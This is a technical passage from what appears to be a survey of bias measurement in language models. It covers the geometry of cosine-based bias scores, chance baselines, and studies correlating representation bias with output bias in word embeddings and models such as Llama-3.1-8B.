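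| cos(d, r) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Readout w | (1, −1) | (1/3, −1) |
| w · d | 0 | 0 |

The output is identical in both columns, but the bias score rises from 0 to 0.8. The reference direction r and the readout w start as the same pair of numbers but change differently, because r is a difference between hidden states and w multiplies them. Yao and colleagues give the general rule: if a matrix A transforms the hidden states, a difference v becomes Av and a readout w becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, so their dot product stays the same. Any such change of coordinates therefore preserves a right angle between a readout and a group direction, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling always preserve one between two group or concept directions.

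Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that this problem occurs in recommender systems that predict users' choices from dot products between user and item vectors. Under one common training objective, stretching a coordinate of the user vectors and shrinking the same coordinate of the item vectors leaves every prediction unchanged. In one special case, such a rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. Another objective, which penalises large user vectors and large item vectors separately, does not allow this rescaling, but Steck and colleagues do not claim that the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity. They proved these results only for linear models, but expect deep models to have similar or larger problems because training may scale each layer differently.

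*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the mathematics but blames the training objective. It argues that if training forces every item vector to have length 1, stretching a coordinate would break that constraint. The proof has a gap, because shrinking another coordinate can compensate for the stretch. For example, take (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2, and multiply the first coordinate by √1.8 and the second by √0.2. Both vectors still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. The conclusion still normally holds, because no such rescaling is possible with many items whose coordinates vary enough.

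Bouhsine's argument offers little help with language models. Taking the cosine of two hidden states amounts to scaling them to length 1 after training, which Bouhsine concedes does not remove the problem. Bouhsine also lists deep networks among the cases where the warning applies.

### Can a different definition of angle help?

Park and colleagues show that the same freedom exists in the final layer of a language model, where the softmax formula turns dot products into word probabilities. Applying any invertible transformation to the final vectors, and the matching transformation to the word vectors, leaves the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it does not determine the angles.

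They propose choosing the angles on a principle: two concepts that can vary independently, such as male/female and English/French, should be at a right angle. Their "causal inner product" replaces the ordinary dot product a · b with

aᵀ C⁻¹ b

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. This gives less weight to directions in which the word vectors vary a lot. It is one of a family of products that satisfy the principle under their assumptions, and Park and colleagues had no principled reason for preferring it to the others. Among 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, most pairs were nearly at a right angle under this definition, while related ones, such as different changes of verb form, were not.

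Gender and pleasantness can vary independently, so a perfect causal inner product would put them at a right angle in every model, and a bias score based on it would always be zero. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product because correlations in the data can distort ordinary angles. A correlation between gender and occupation makes it harder to separate the two concepts, but it may be what a bias researcher wants to measure.

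The near-right angles may not be informative either. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the same kind of transformation to words for emotions and found that words for joy were almost at a right angle to sadness, although opposites should have a negative cosine. Categories of unrelated words such as "toaster" and "penguin" gave similar results, as did word vectors from an untrained model. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes another alternative, the atomic inner product. A shared direction had distorted the angles between 128 randomly chosen Wikidata entities, and the new inner product centred them near 90 degrees. This removes spurious similarity, but the result for joy and sadness is a reason to check that the method also preserves genuine similarity.

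Ordinary cosines still have meaning. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematical model of next-word prediction, gradient descent tends to place independent concepts almost at right angles in the usual sense, even though the training objective does not require it. A trained model also has a fixed set of coordinates, so its cosines are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but want evidence that an angle is stable across training runs before anyone treats it as more than a property of one run.

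Park and colleagues do not cover the intermediate layers, where most bias researchers measure their directions. How much the representations in those layers can change without affecting the output depends on the architecture. Yao and colleagues show that in standard attention, where a model uses query and key vectors to decide which earlier tokens to use, any invertible transformation of the queries leaves the output unchanged if the keys undergo a compensating one. These transformations can change the cosine similarities between queries or between keys, but they don't change the hidden states, so a bias score from hidden states is more reliable in this respect than one from queries or keys.

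### How large a cosine can arise by chance

The squares of the n entries in a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. The vector's cosine with a fixed direction behaves like one of its entries and therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√n. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B this is 1/64, or about 0.016, and 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031. By this standard, a cosine of 0.05 is well above chance.

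The calculation assumes that random vectors point equally often in every direction, which hidden states do not. If all the vectors lay in a plane and spread evenly around it, the standard deviation would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Luo and colleagues show how much this matters in practice. They generated random directions in three ways and calculated their cosines with the sycophancy steering vector:

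| Source of the random directions | Standard deviation of cosine | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions equally | 0.014 | 0% |
| The eight main principal components of the hidden states | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| The original pairs, each reversed at random | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The first figure matches the formula, since Qwen3-14B has 5,120 dimensions and 1/√5,120 is 0.014. The last figure is about forty times as large. Reversing pairs at random should destroy the concept, because the direction no longer consistently separates sycophantic from honest answers. The cosine can still be large because real differences within the pairs lie partly along one line. If they lay entirely along it, any combination of reversals would give a vector on the same line, with a cosine of 1 or −1.

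Adding more pairs does not solve this, because the vector's component along the line and its total length shrink at the same rate, which keeps their ratio roughly constant. Luo and colleagues simulated the procedure for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, and the standard deviation was at least 0.44 in every one.

A bias researcher can build a similar baseline by randomly swapping the "male" and "female" labels within pairs, recalculating d, and recording its cosine with r each time. This applies the idea behind WEAT's permutation test to hidden states. If a quarter of the shuffled directions have a cosine above 0.5, an observed cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence of an association, even though the formula for 4,096 dimensions puts it 32 standard deviations above zero.

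In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) studied trust in GPT-J-6B, which also has 4,096 dimensions, and derived their baseline from other concepts. They chose 30 emotions and attitudes, such as happiness, jealousy and cooperation, and counted Katherine's attitude towards her colleague Alice and Alice's towards Katherine as separate concepts. GPT-4o wrote one-line stories that showed each attitude or its opposite. Each concept's direction was the difference in means between these two sets of stories, averaged over all 28 layers. The resulting 60 directions formed 1,770 pairs. The top fifth of the cosines were above 0.6, so they used 0.6 as their threshold for strong alignment.

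Trust had a cosine of 0.92 with confidence, which passed, and 0.43 with fulfilment, which did not. A cosine of 0.43 would be about 27 standard deviations from zero under the formula for random directions, but it is typical among attitudes between colleagues in this model.

The threshold of 0.6 marks the most similar fifth of pairs in this set of 60 concepts. A pair above it is not necessarily more similar than chance would predict, because a fifth of the pairs would be above a threshold defined this way in any set. Many of the concepts are also related. The stories tend to contrast friendly with unfriendly behaviour, so much of the similarity may come from that general contrast. Using another set of concepts, or a single layer instead of the average across layers, would give a different threshold. A study of gender or race would need to calculate its own, using comparison directions from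 the same model, layer and kind of text.

### Later layers and concepts with several dimensions

Between a middle layer and the answer, a model performs many nonlinear operations, so no single w describes the decision. For a small movement, the gradient of the output f takes its place:

change in output ≈ λ(∇f(h) · v)

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* defines a model's sensitivity to a concept in this way. The gradient depends on h, so the relevant angle can differ between texts.

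Suppose a hiring score equals h₁ × h₂, where h₁ is positive for women and negative for men, and h₂ is 1 for nursing jobs and −1 for engineering jobs. The gradient along the gender direction is h₂, so moving towards female raises the score for nursing jobs and lowers it for engineering jobs. If there are equal numbers of both jobs, the average gradient along gender is zero. The gender direction is then at a right angle to the average gradient, even though gender affects every applicant's score.

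Even for a single text, a right angle rules out an effect only for small movements. For example, if the score were −h₁², its gradient along gender would be zero for an applicant with a neutral hidden state (h₁ = 0), but moving far towards either male or female would still lower the score.

A single direction may also not be enough to represent the concept. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) represents a concept with several categories as a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle. Race and religion each have several categories, so any study that reduces either to one direction has to choose two groups to compare.

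Suppose three groups have average hidden states (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the decision direction is w = (1, 0). The second and third groups receive the same average score because the difference between them, (0, 2), is at a right angle to w. The first group's average score is 3 points higher. All three average scores can be equal only if w is at a right angle to the differences between the first group and each of the others, and therefore to every direction in the plane that contains those differences.

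## Early correlation studies on word and sentence embeddings

Between 2019 and 2022, several teams tested whether representation scores agree with output bias. They used word embeddings such as word2vec and early language models such as BERT and GPT-2, none with more than 2.7 billion parameters. Their numbers are too dated to serve as estimates for current models, but the studies uncovered several ways in which comparing representation scores with output bias can go wrong.

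### Removing the gender direction

Early work on debiasing treated a lower bias score as a sign of a fairer embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues set every neutral word's projection on the gender direction to zero, which makes the direct bias score zero. Another method, GN-GloVe, trains embeddings to keep most of the gender information in the last coordinate, which users can drop.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined what gender information remained after these two methods were applied. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original projection, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then grouped these words into two clusters without using gender labels and checked whether the clusters matched the original male and female groups. In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words and used it to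 predict the gender association of 4,000 others. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy in both tests.

| | Bolukbasi's method: before | After | GN-GloVe: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier is right | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Removing one direction out of 300 hardly changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A system that learns from past hiring data to reject applicants described by one of these words may therefore also reject those described by the others. The bias also remained measurable with other cosine scores. When Gonen and Goldberg ran WEAT with male and female names on the debiased embeddings, all three gender tests remained significant.

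These results show that gender information is still available after debiasing, not that any application uses it.

### Hundreds of trained models

By 2020, a third of all papers on bias in language processing concerned word embeddings, according to a survey from that year. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no research confirming that less bias in an embedding means less bias in the application built on it. They tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* by training hundreds of models for three applications:

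| Application | Text used for the embeddings | Output bias |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference | Wikipedia | Gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped WinoBias sentences |
| English hate speech detection | English tweets | Gap between tweets aimed at men and at women |
| Spanish hate speech detection | Spanish tweets | Gaps for tweets aimed at women and at migrants |

They calculated each gap for both precision and recall. In hate speech detection, precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hate speech, and recall is the share of hate speech tweets that the system flags.

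A correlation study needs embeddings with different amounts of bias, so the team made some less biased and others more biased. One method deleted up to 5% of the training text, either stereotyped sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or anti-stereotyped ones. The other, called Attract-Repel, moved selected words closer together or further apart in a finished embedding. The team avoided methods that remove a gender direction, because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that these leave the groupings of words intact. After each change, the team recalculated WEAT, trained the application on the new embedding and measured the bias in the application's output.

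They presented the correlations as scatterplots and described them in words, from moderately negative to moderately positive:

| Application and bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall, only after changes to the training text |

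In English hate speech detection, the correlation between WEAT and bias in recall was moderately positive when the team altered finished embeddings and moderately negative when they altered the training text, so the two trends cancelled out. The same change in WEAT could therefore accompany more or less output bias, depending on how the team had produced it. The embedding algorithm also mattered. Before any alteration, the fastText system's precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women, while the word2vec system's was 4 points lower.

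The Spanish results are weaker evidence because they come from fewer data points, and the team thought the one positive correlation was probably noise. They also had to rebuild the Spanish word lists because almost all the nouns for both science and art in an existing translation of WEAT were grammatically feminine, which distorts any comparison with male and female words.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised researchers to test applications for bias directly rather than use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. Their data support this advice, since no relation held across tasks, languages and embeddings. However, the paper's title, "Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias", is too strong, because WEAT did correlate with coreference bias in word2vec.

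### Matching the word lists

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected coreference to show the clearest relation because they thought WEAT and WinoBias, which both use common career words, were closely matched. Katô and Miyao (2024) disputed that match in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. One WEAT test compares words such as "algebra" with words such as "poetry", while WinoBias is about jobs such as physician and secretary. An embedding might be biased about school subjects but not about jobs.

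They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings, more than twice as many data points as in the original. To match WEAT to WinoBias, they took the job titles from WinoBias itself and compared them with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they picked words typical of hateful and harmless tweets and of the two groups being compared. They also added a racial comparison, between tweets that a language model classified as white-sounding and as African-American-sounding. These are the rank correlations between WEAT and output bias:

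| Output test | Original WEAT lists | Matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender and race | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

The change for WinoBias is large, but Katô and Miyao used the word lists both to compute the score and to alter the embeddings. With the matched lists, they moved job titles towards or away from gendered words. WinoBias tests these same associations, so the alteration probably changed both measures directly. With the original lists, they mostly moved other words, so there was less reason for WinoBias results to change. The correlation of about 0.9 shows that WEAT can track deliberately varied bias, but it is weaker evidence that WEAT could rank embeddings that differ for other reasons.

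A WEAT score of 0 also doesn't mean that a system is unbiased, even when WEAT correlates strongly with the system's bias. When WEAT was 0, the coreference system still scored about 0.1 higher on stereotyped sentences, on a 0-to-1 scale that combines precision and recall.

Matching barely helped with hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao predicted that if an embedding associates African-American-sounding words with hateful ones, the detector should flag more of that group's tweets, which lowers precision and raises recall for the group. All eight matched correlations for precision and recall have the predicted sign, but only one is statistically significant. Katô and Miyao suggest that the relation is weak because WEAT measures only word associations, and the detector has to judge a whole tweet, which can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

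### Comparisons of early language models

Delobelle and colleagues found that bias scores for BERT-type models depend heavily on the sentence frame and the token. They then compared several representation scores with output bias. They fine-tuned, or further trained, five models on the Bias in Bios task and measured the gap between women and men.

Most of the correlations were negative. A valid SEAT score should correlate positively with the Bias in Bios gap, because both increase with bias. Delobelle and colleagues nevertheless call the negative correlations expected, on the grounds that the gap increases with bias. They attribute part of the poor agreement to differences in sentence frames and token choice. With only five models, a correlation has to be above 0.88 or below −0.88 to be statistically significant, so the comparison cannot establish much about whether the measures agree.

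Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) made a larger comparison in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, using 19 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They measured bias in the representations with CEAT, which adapts WEAT to word vectors that depend on context. For each model, they calculated how much CEAT varied between groups, such as racial groups, and compared this with the variation in three output tests. Two of them, Jigsaw and HateXplain, measure how often a toxicity classifier wrongly flags text that mentions a group. The third, BOLD, measures the toxicity and sentiment of the text a model writes after a prompt about a group. Only 12 of the models were suitable for BOLD.

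CEAT originally used pleasant and unpleasant words. Cao and colleagues then replaced these with 20 toxic and 20 "anti-toxic" words, to match the toxicity tests. Each cell gives the correlation before and after the replacement:

| Output test | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw toxicity | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| HateXplain | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
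| BOLD toxicity | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| BOLD sentiment | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

The average correlation with the nine toxicity results rose from 0.11 to 0.39. For sentiment, the new words made the correlation worse for gender and race, but not for religion. The gender and race results are what one would expect if word lists work best for the kind of bias they describe. A correlation has to reach about 0.46 with 19 models, or 0.58 with 12, to be significant. Only three of the 24 correlations in the table do, and chance alone would produce about one.

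Katô and Miyao object that nobody had altered the bias of these 19 models, so the comparison may have covered too narrow a range of bias. The models also differ in size, training text and architecture, any of which could affect one measure and not the other.

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, avoided some of these problems by varying only the texts used to compute the representation score. They used models fine-tuned on several versions of Bias in Bios, including one with words such as "he" and "she" removed. Their score measured how easily a classifier can extract gender from the hidden states, not cosine similarity. For output bias, they tested whether a predicted occupation was equally likely to be correct for women and men.

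Representation scores calculated on Bias in Bios accounted for 57% of the variation in output bias in a linear fit (r² = 0.567, a correlation of about 0.75 in absolute value). Scores calculated on WinoBias sentences accounted for 2.5% (r² = 0.025, a correlation of about 0.16 in absolute value). The models and their outputs were the same, so the difference came entirely from the texts used to calculate the scores.

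### How noise hides a real relation

A weak correlation can also result from measurement error. Reliability can be expressed as a number from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between models. If the errors in two scores are independent, then:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

If the true correlation between representation bias and output bias is 0.8, and the two scores have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the expected correlation between the measured scores is 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.52. With a perfect true correlation, it would be about 0.65.

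With few models, the observed value can also be far from the expected one. If the expected correlation is 0.52, about 95% of studies would find values in these ranges:

| Number of models | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.67 to 0.96 |
| 12 | −0.08 to 0.84 |
| 19 | 0.09 to 0.79 |

A study of 12 models would fail to reach statistical significance more than half the time, even if the true relation were fairly strong. Many of the weak results for early language models are therefore compatible with either a fairly strong relation or none.

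In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) tested how noisy the cosines are. They trained 32 embeddings for each combination of three text collections and two algorithms, changing only the random starting point. Most words' gender scores had a reliability above 0.6. In one set of embeddings, scores with a reliability below 0.5 were about ten times as common in the full vocabulary as among frequent words, though still only 0.1% of the total.

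Du and colleagues found less agreement between three rules for calculating the score, based on cosines, projections and a word's nearest neighbours. Their consistency statistic was low for most words, even though the rules' scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. These results may be compatible, because the statistic measures whether a word's score changes similarly under each rule when the gender pair changes, for example from "father" and "mother" to "he" and "she". The rules can differ in this and still rank the words similarly.

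Noise pulls a correlation towards zero on average but does not reverse it, so it cannot account for a genuine negative relation. The matched result of 0.91 in Katô and Miyao's study would also be unlikely if either score were very noisy, since the product of the two reliabilities would have to be at least about 0.83. However, the same test is less reliable for a set of models with nearly equal bias, because error then makes up more of the variation in scores.

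The formula also fails if the errors in the two scores are related. When both scores come from the same texts, peculiarities of those texts can affect both and raise the correlation. This may explain part of Orgad and Belinkov's r² of 0.567 and makes results from matched data harder to interpret.

### Faults in the output tests

Correlation studies usually treat an output test as the standard that a representation score has to meet. Rebalancing the test set can reverse the output test's result for the same model, and a representation score could hardly agree with both results. Orgad and Belinkov tested one classifier on three versions of the Bias in Bios test set: the original, and two with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. For each occupation, they calculated the gap in precision between women and men, then correlated the gaps with the share of women in that occupation in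 the training data. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set, −0.80 when they balanced it by repeating biographies, and −0.89 when they balanced it by removing some.

Tests of generated text have other weaknesses. Cao and colleagues found that some of BOLD's prompts about religion already contained toxic or stereotyped content. After they removed these prompts, the correlation between CEAT and sentiment for religion rose from −0.42 to 0.11. They also found that raising GPT-2's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%, even though the model itself was unchanged.

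Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, found similar problems in newer models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They studied tests that compare the probability of a stereotype with that of the same sentence about another group. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gives both "are good at math" and "are bad at math" a higher probability after "Girls" than after "Boys". The first result alone would suggest a bias in favour of girls. The models showed this kind of contradiction on 17–30% of the stereotypes, depending on the model and language.

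They correct for this by subtracting one comparison from the other. The average log-probability per token is 0.33 lower for boys than for girls on "good at math" and 0.48 lower on "bad at math". The difference is +0.15, so relative to girls, the model associates boys more with being good at math. WEAT already contrasts both the groups and the attributes in this way, as does the cosine between a group direction and a reference direction.

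The corrected scores still depend on wording. Stepanova and colleagues wrote paraphrases of each stereotype, split them at random into two halves, and checked whether both halves ranked the stereotypes in the same order. The average rank correlation was between 0.62 and 0.68, depending on how they calculated the score, and was highest in English and lowest in Chinese. A test with a single wording would be even less reliable. Reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 are therefore realistic assumptions for this kind of test. However, these correlations measure how stable the ranking of stereotypes is within a model, and a ranking of models could be more or less stable.

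### Which objections apply to current models

In the word-embedding studies, researchers measured the vectors and then trained a separate system on them, which could learn new bias from its own data or make no use of the bias in the vectors. A current language model computes its answer from the same hidden states that researchers measure, so this reason for a weak correlation mostly no longer applies. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought more layers were unlikely to change their result, but some later experiments on larger models found strong correlations.

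The objection about matching still fully applies, and Orgad and Belinkov's evidence for it came from hidden states. A gender direction taken from sentences about families may be only weakly related to how a model judges loan applications. Most current models lack the special first token that made many BERT scores unstable, but researchers still have to choose a layer, a token position and a set of sentences.

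Gonen and Goldberg's objection still applies, and hidden states with thousands of dimensions have even more room for gender information outside a single direction. A cosine near zero with one gender direction therefore doesn't show that a model has no gender information to use. Small samples are also still a problem, since a correlation across a dozen current models can vary by chance as widely as one across a dozen early models. Researchers can at least estimate how much noise weakens a correlation by splitting their sentences in half and reporting the reliability of both scores.

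## Correlation within one model, text by text

Comparisons across models have few data points and mix differences in bias with other differences between the models. Testing a single model on thousands of texts avoids both problems. Researchers can then ask the narrower question of whether texts that lie further along a gender direction also get more gendered predictions.

*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025), the published version of *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, reports correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 in eight models. Cyberey, Ji and Evans measured projections rather than cosines. They built the gender direction from the models' own answers, which accounts for part of the correlation.

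### Building a direction from the model's answers

The texts are sentences that ChatGPT wrote using gender-coded words, such as adjectives that people associate with men or women. Most also state the person's gender explicitly, so Cyberey and colleagues replaced those terms with neutral ones in half of the dataset. The model's task is to identify which gender each sentence describes. Some models do not answer directly, so the prompt also includes the start of the answer, such as "The gender mentioned is".

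The disparity score s of a text is the probability that the next token is a female word ("female", "she", "woman" and so on) minus the probability that it is a male one. If the model gives female words a probability of 0.7 and male words 0.1, the score is 0.6. Texts above 0.05 count as female-leaning, texts below −0.05 as male-leaning, and the rest as neutral. For each model, the team sampled 800 female-leaning and 800 male-leaning prompts.

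At every layer, they took the hidden state h of the last token and subtracted n, the average hidden state of the neutral texts. They then averaged the results for the female-leaning texts, weighting each text by its disparity score:

f = Σ s(h − n) / Σ s

The same formula for the male-leaning texts gives m. The candidate direction, which they call the weighted mean difference, is

v = f/‖f‖ − m/‖m‖

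A text with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1. Scaling f and m to length 1 before subtracting them prevents the gender whose texts lie further from neutral from dominating the direction. It is also the only reason the neutral texts affect the result, since n would otherwise cancel. If f = (3, 4) and m = (−1, 0), the plain difference is (4, 4), at 45 degrees to the first axis. After scaling, the difference is (1.6, 0.8), at about 27 degrees.

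To choose a layer, the team projected a separate set of validation texts onto each candidate and looked for projections with the wrong sign, such as a negative projection for a female-leaning text. The error for a layer is

√(average of s² over all texts, with s² set to zero where the sign is right)

A mistake on a text with a score of 0.9 adds 81 times as much to the average as a mistake on one with a score of 0.1. The layer used was the one with the lowest error, excluding the 5% of layers closest to the output.

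### Results for eight models

The table shows the Pearson correlation r between projection and disparity score on 1,600 validation prompts. The bias score is the root mean square of the disparity scores. The last column gives the bias score after the team removed each hidden state's projection onto the weighted direction while the model ran.

| Model | r, difference in means | r, weighted method | Bias score before | Bias score after |
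|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

The weighted method did better than the difference in means in six models and equally well in two. The largest gap was in Qwen-7B, where the difference in means put some male-leaning texts on the female side. The weighted method was also not very sensitive to the threshold for neutral texts. Across eight values between 0.01 and 0.3, the bias score after removal changed by less than 0.05 in each model.

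### How much of the agreement is built in

Suppose the disparity scores of the female-leaning texts add up to S and those of the male-leaning texts to −S. Without the scaling to length 1, the direction is then

f − m = Σ sh / S, summed over both groups

This direction is the one whose projections have the largest covariance with the disparity scores in the training texts. The method therefore chooses a direction for its agreement with the output and then measures that agreement. The difference in means used in this study has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it is computed from texts sorted by the same scores.

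Testing on new texts guards against a direction that fits only the training sentences, but the test is still not independent, because the validation prompts reword the same question and the score uses the same list of gendered tokens. The hidden state also comes from the last token before the answer, and the correlation rose towards the later layers. In the final layer, the log-odds of "female" over "male" are exactly a dot product with the hidden state, so a direction taken from a late layer may largely reflect the model preparing to write one of those words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen direction came from layer 25 of 32.

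A high disparity score also often reflects a correct answer rather than stereotyping. If a sentence says "she", a score near 1 shows that the model identified the gender correctly. Mistral-Nemo's bias score of 0.02 after removal is so low that the model must have largely stopped identifying gender even where the text states it.

Most of the models' disparity scores formed three clusters, near −1, 0 and 1, which makes a high correlation easy to reach. Suppose a third of the texts lie around each of −0.9, 0 and 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each cluster. If the projection equals the center of a text's cluster plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is 0.92, although the projection contains no information about which texts within a cluster are more gendered. A correlation calculated only on sentences without explicit gender terms would be more informative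 about stereotyping.

### Moving the direction to other tasks

Cyberey and colleagues applied the same gender direction to Winogenerated, a set of sentences with a missing pronoun. In one, a surgeon assures a patient that "__ would do the best possible job". The model fills the blank with a female, male or neutral pronoun. The bias score is the difference between the probabilities of the female and male pronouns, and an early version of the paper plots it against the projections for Qwen-1.8B. This test is stricter than the main one because the direction came from different texts and a different question. The outputs are still closely related, since "she" and "he" were among the words used to build the direction.

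For this test the team re-centred the hidden states by subtracting the average hidden state of a sample of Winogenerated texts. If c is that average and v has length 1, the new projection is

(h − c) · v = h · v − c · v

Re-centring shifts every projection by the same amount, so it cannot change their correlation with the bias scores, but it moves the zero point. Projections of 4, 5 and 6 would all count as female before re-centring, and become −1, 0 and 1 afterwards. The sign of a projection therefore does not carry over from one task to another without a new reference point. After re-centring, zero means the average for this task, so if all the sentences lean male, the projections no longer show it. With cosines, re-centring could also change the correlation, because it alters the angles.

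The team also steered Qwen-1.8B on about 1,200 of these sentences. Removing the gender component made neutral pronouns the most probable on average, with female and male pronouns at similar, lower probabilities. Strengthening the component in either direction raised the probability of the matching pronoun.

Each prompt in the occupation test gave a person's name and one of nine industries, and the model had to state the person's job. The test used 100 female, 100 male and 100 neutral names. Apart from the names, the prompts contained no gendered words. Qwen-1.8B's projections were positive for feminine names, negative for masculine ones and closest to zero for neutral ones. Its answers differed most for "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology, and for "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. Removing the gender component narrowed the gap for most common job titles.

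The projections in this test mainly show that the model identifies women's names. The study compared groups of names and did not correlate each prompt's projection with the job in the answer, so it does not show that the names furthest along the direction get the most stereotyped jobs.

The same method gave strong correlations for race in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo when the task was to infer a speaker's likely race from their dialect. Here too, the output was a direct statement of the attribute. The group later used such directions in its 2026 audit of decisions.

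### A direction from word pairs

A more independent test needs a direction that does not come from the model's answers. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) used nine of Bolukbasi's ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", leaving out "Mary" and "John" because they planned to test first names. They averaged each word's hidden state over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts and applied the midpoint form of PCA. The first component explained 32–42% of the variance in four models.

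They then projected 470 first names onto this direction, averaging each name's hidden state over a fixed set of Wikipedia sentences. In a separate prompt, they asked the model whether a person with that name was male or female and recorded the probability of "female". US records supplied the actual share of women among people with each name, which the team grouped into ten bands. These are the Pearson correlations across names:

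| Pair of measures | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer and actual share of women | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Projection and actual share of women | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Projection and model's answer | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The correlation of 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B is much lower than the 0.98 that Cyberey and colleagues found in the same model. Some of the drop is expected, because the hidden states and the answers came from different prompts, and a name carries less information than a sentence that states a gender. But a researcher who wants to use a direction to predict behaviour elsewhere would also be taking the hidden states and the answers from different prompts.

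The three correlations also allow a stricter test: whether the projection predicts the answer among names with the same actual share of women. With p for the projection, a for the answer and g for the actual share, the partial correlation is

(r_pa − r_pg × r_ag) / √((1 − r_pg²)(1 − r_ag²))

The result is about 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.15 for Mistral-7B. The projection and the answer correlate mostly because both follow the facts about names. The projection is a poor guide to where the model's answers depart from those facts, though noise in the projection could be part of the reason.

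An and colleagues also placed an occupation in the prompt, as in "Jody is a nurse", and compared the name's hidden state before and after it. Occupations with mostly women moved the projection towards female and raised the probability of "female", while occupations with mostly men did the opposite. The projection moved more for names that both sexes use than for strongly gendered ones. Because the name stays the same, differences between names cannot explain the link between projection and answer. However, the output is again a statement about gender, not a decision about a person.

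### Predicting occupations from biographies

For a task with a consequential output, An and colleagues asked each model to identify a person's occupation from a biography. They took 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations from Bias in Bios and inserted each of the 470 names into every biography, which made about 3.55 million prompts per model.

Two correlations across names summarise each occupation. The bias coefficient relates the actual share of women with a name to how often the model identifies the occupation correctly. The internal coefficient is the rank correlation between the name's projection and the probability of the correct occupation. A positive value in either case means that the model does better with feminine names. Some results for Llama-3.1-8B:

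| Occupation | Women in the biographies | Bias coefficient | Internal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 93% | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 91% | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Journalist | 50% | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Professor | 45% | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Accountant | 37% | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Physician | 49% | −0.14 | −0.34 |
| Pastor | 24% | −0.55 | −0.65 |

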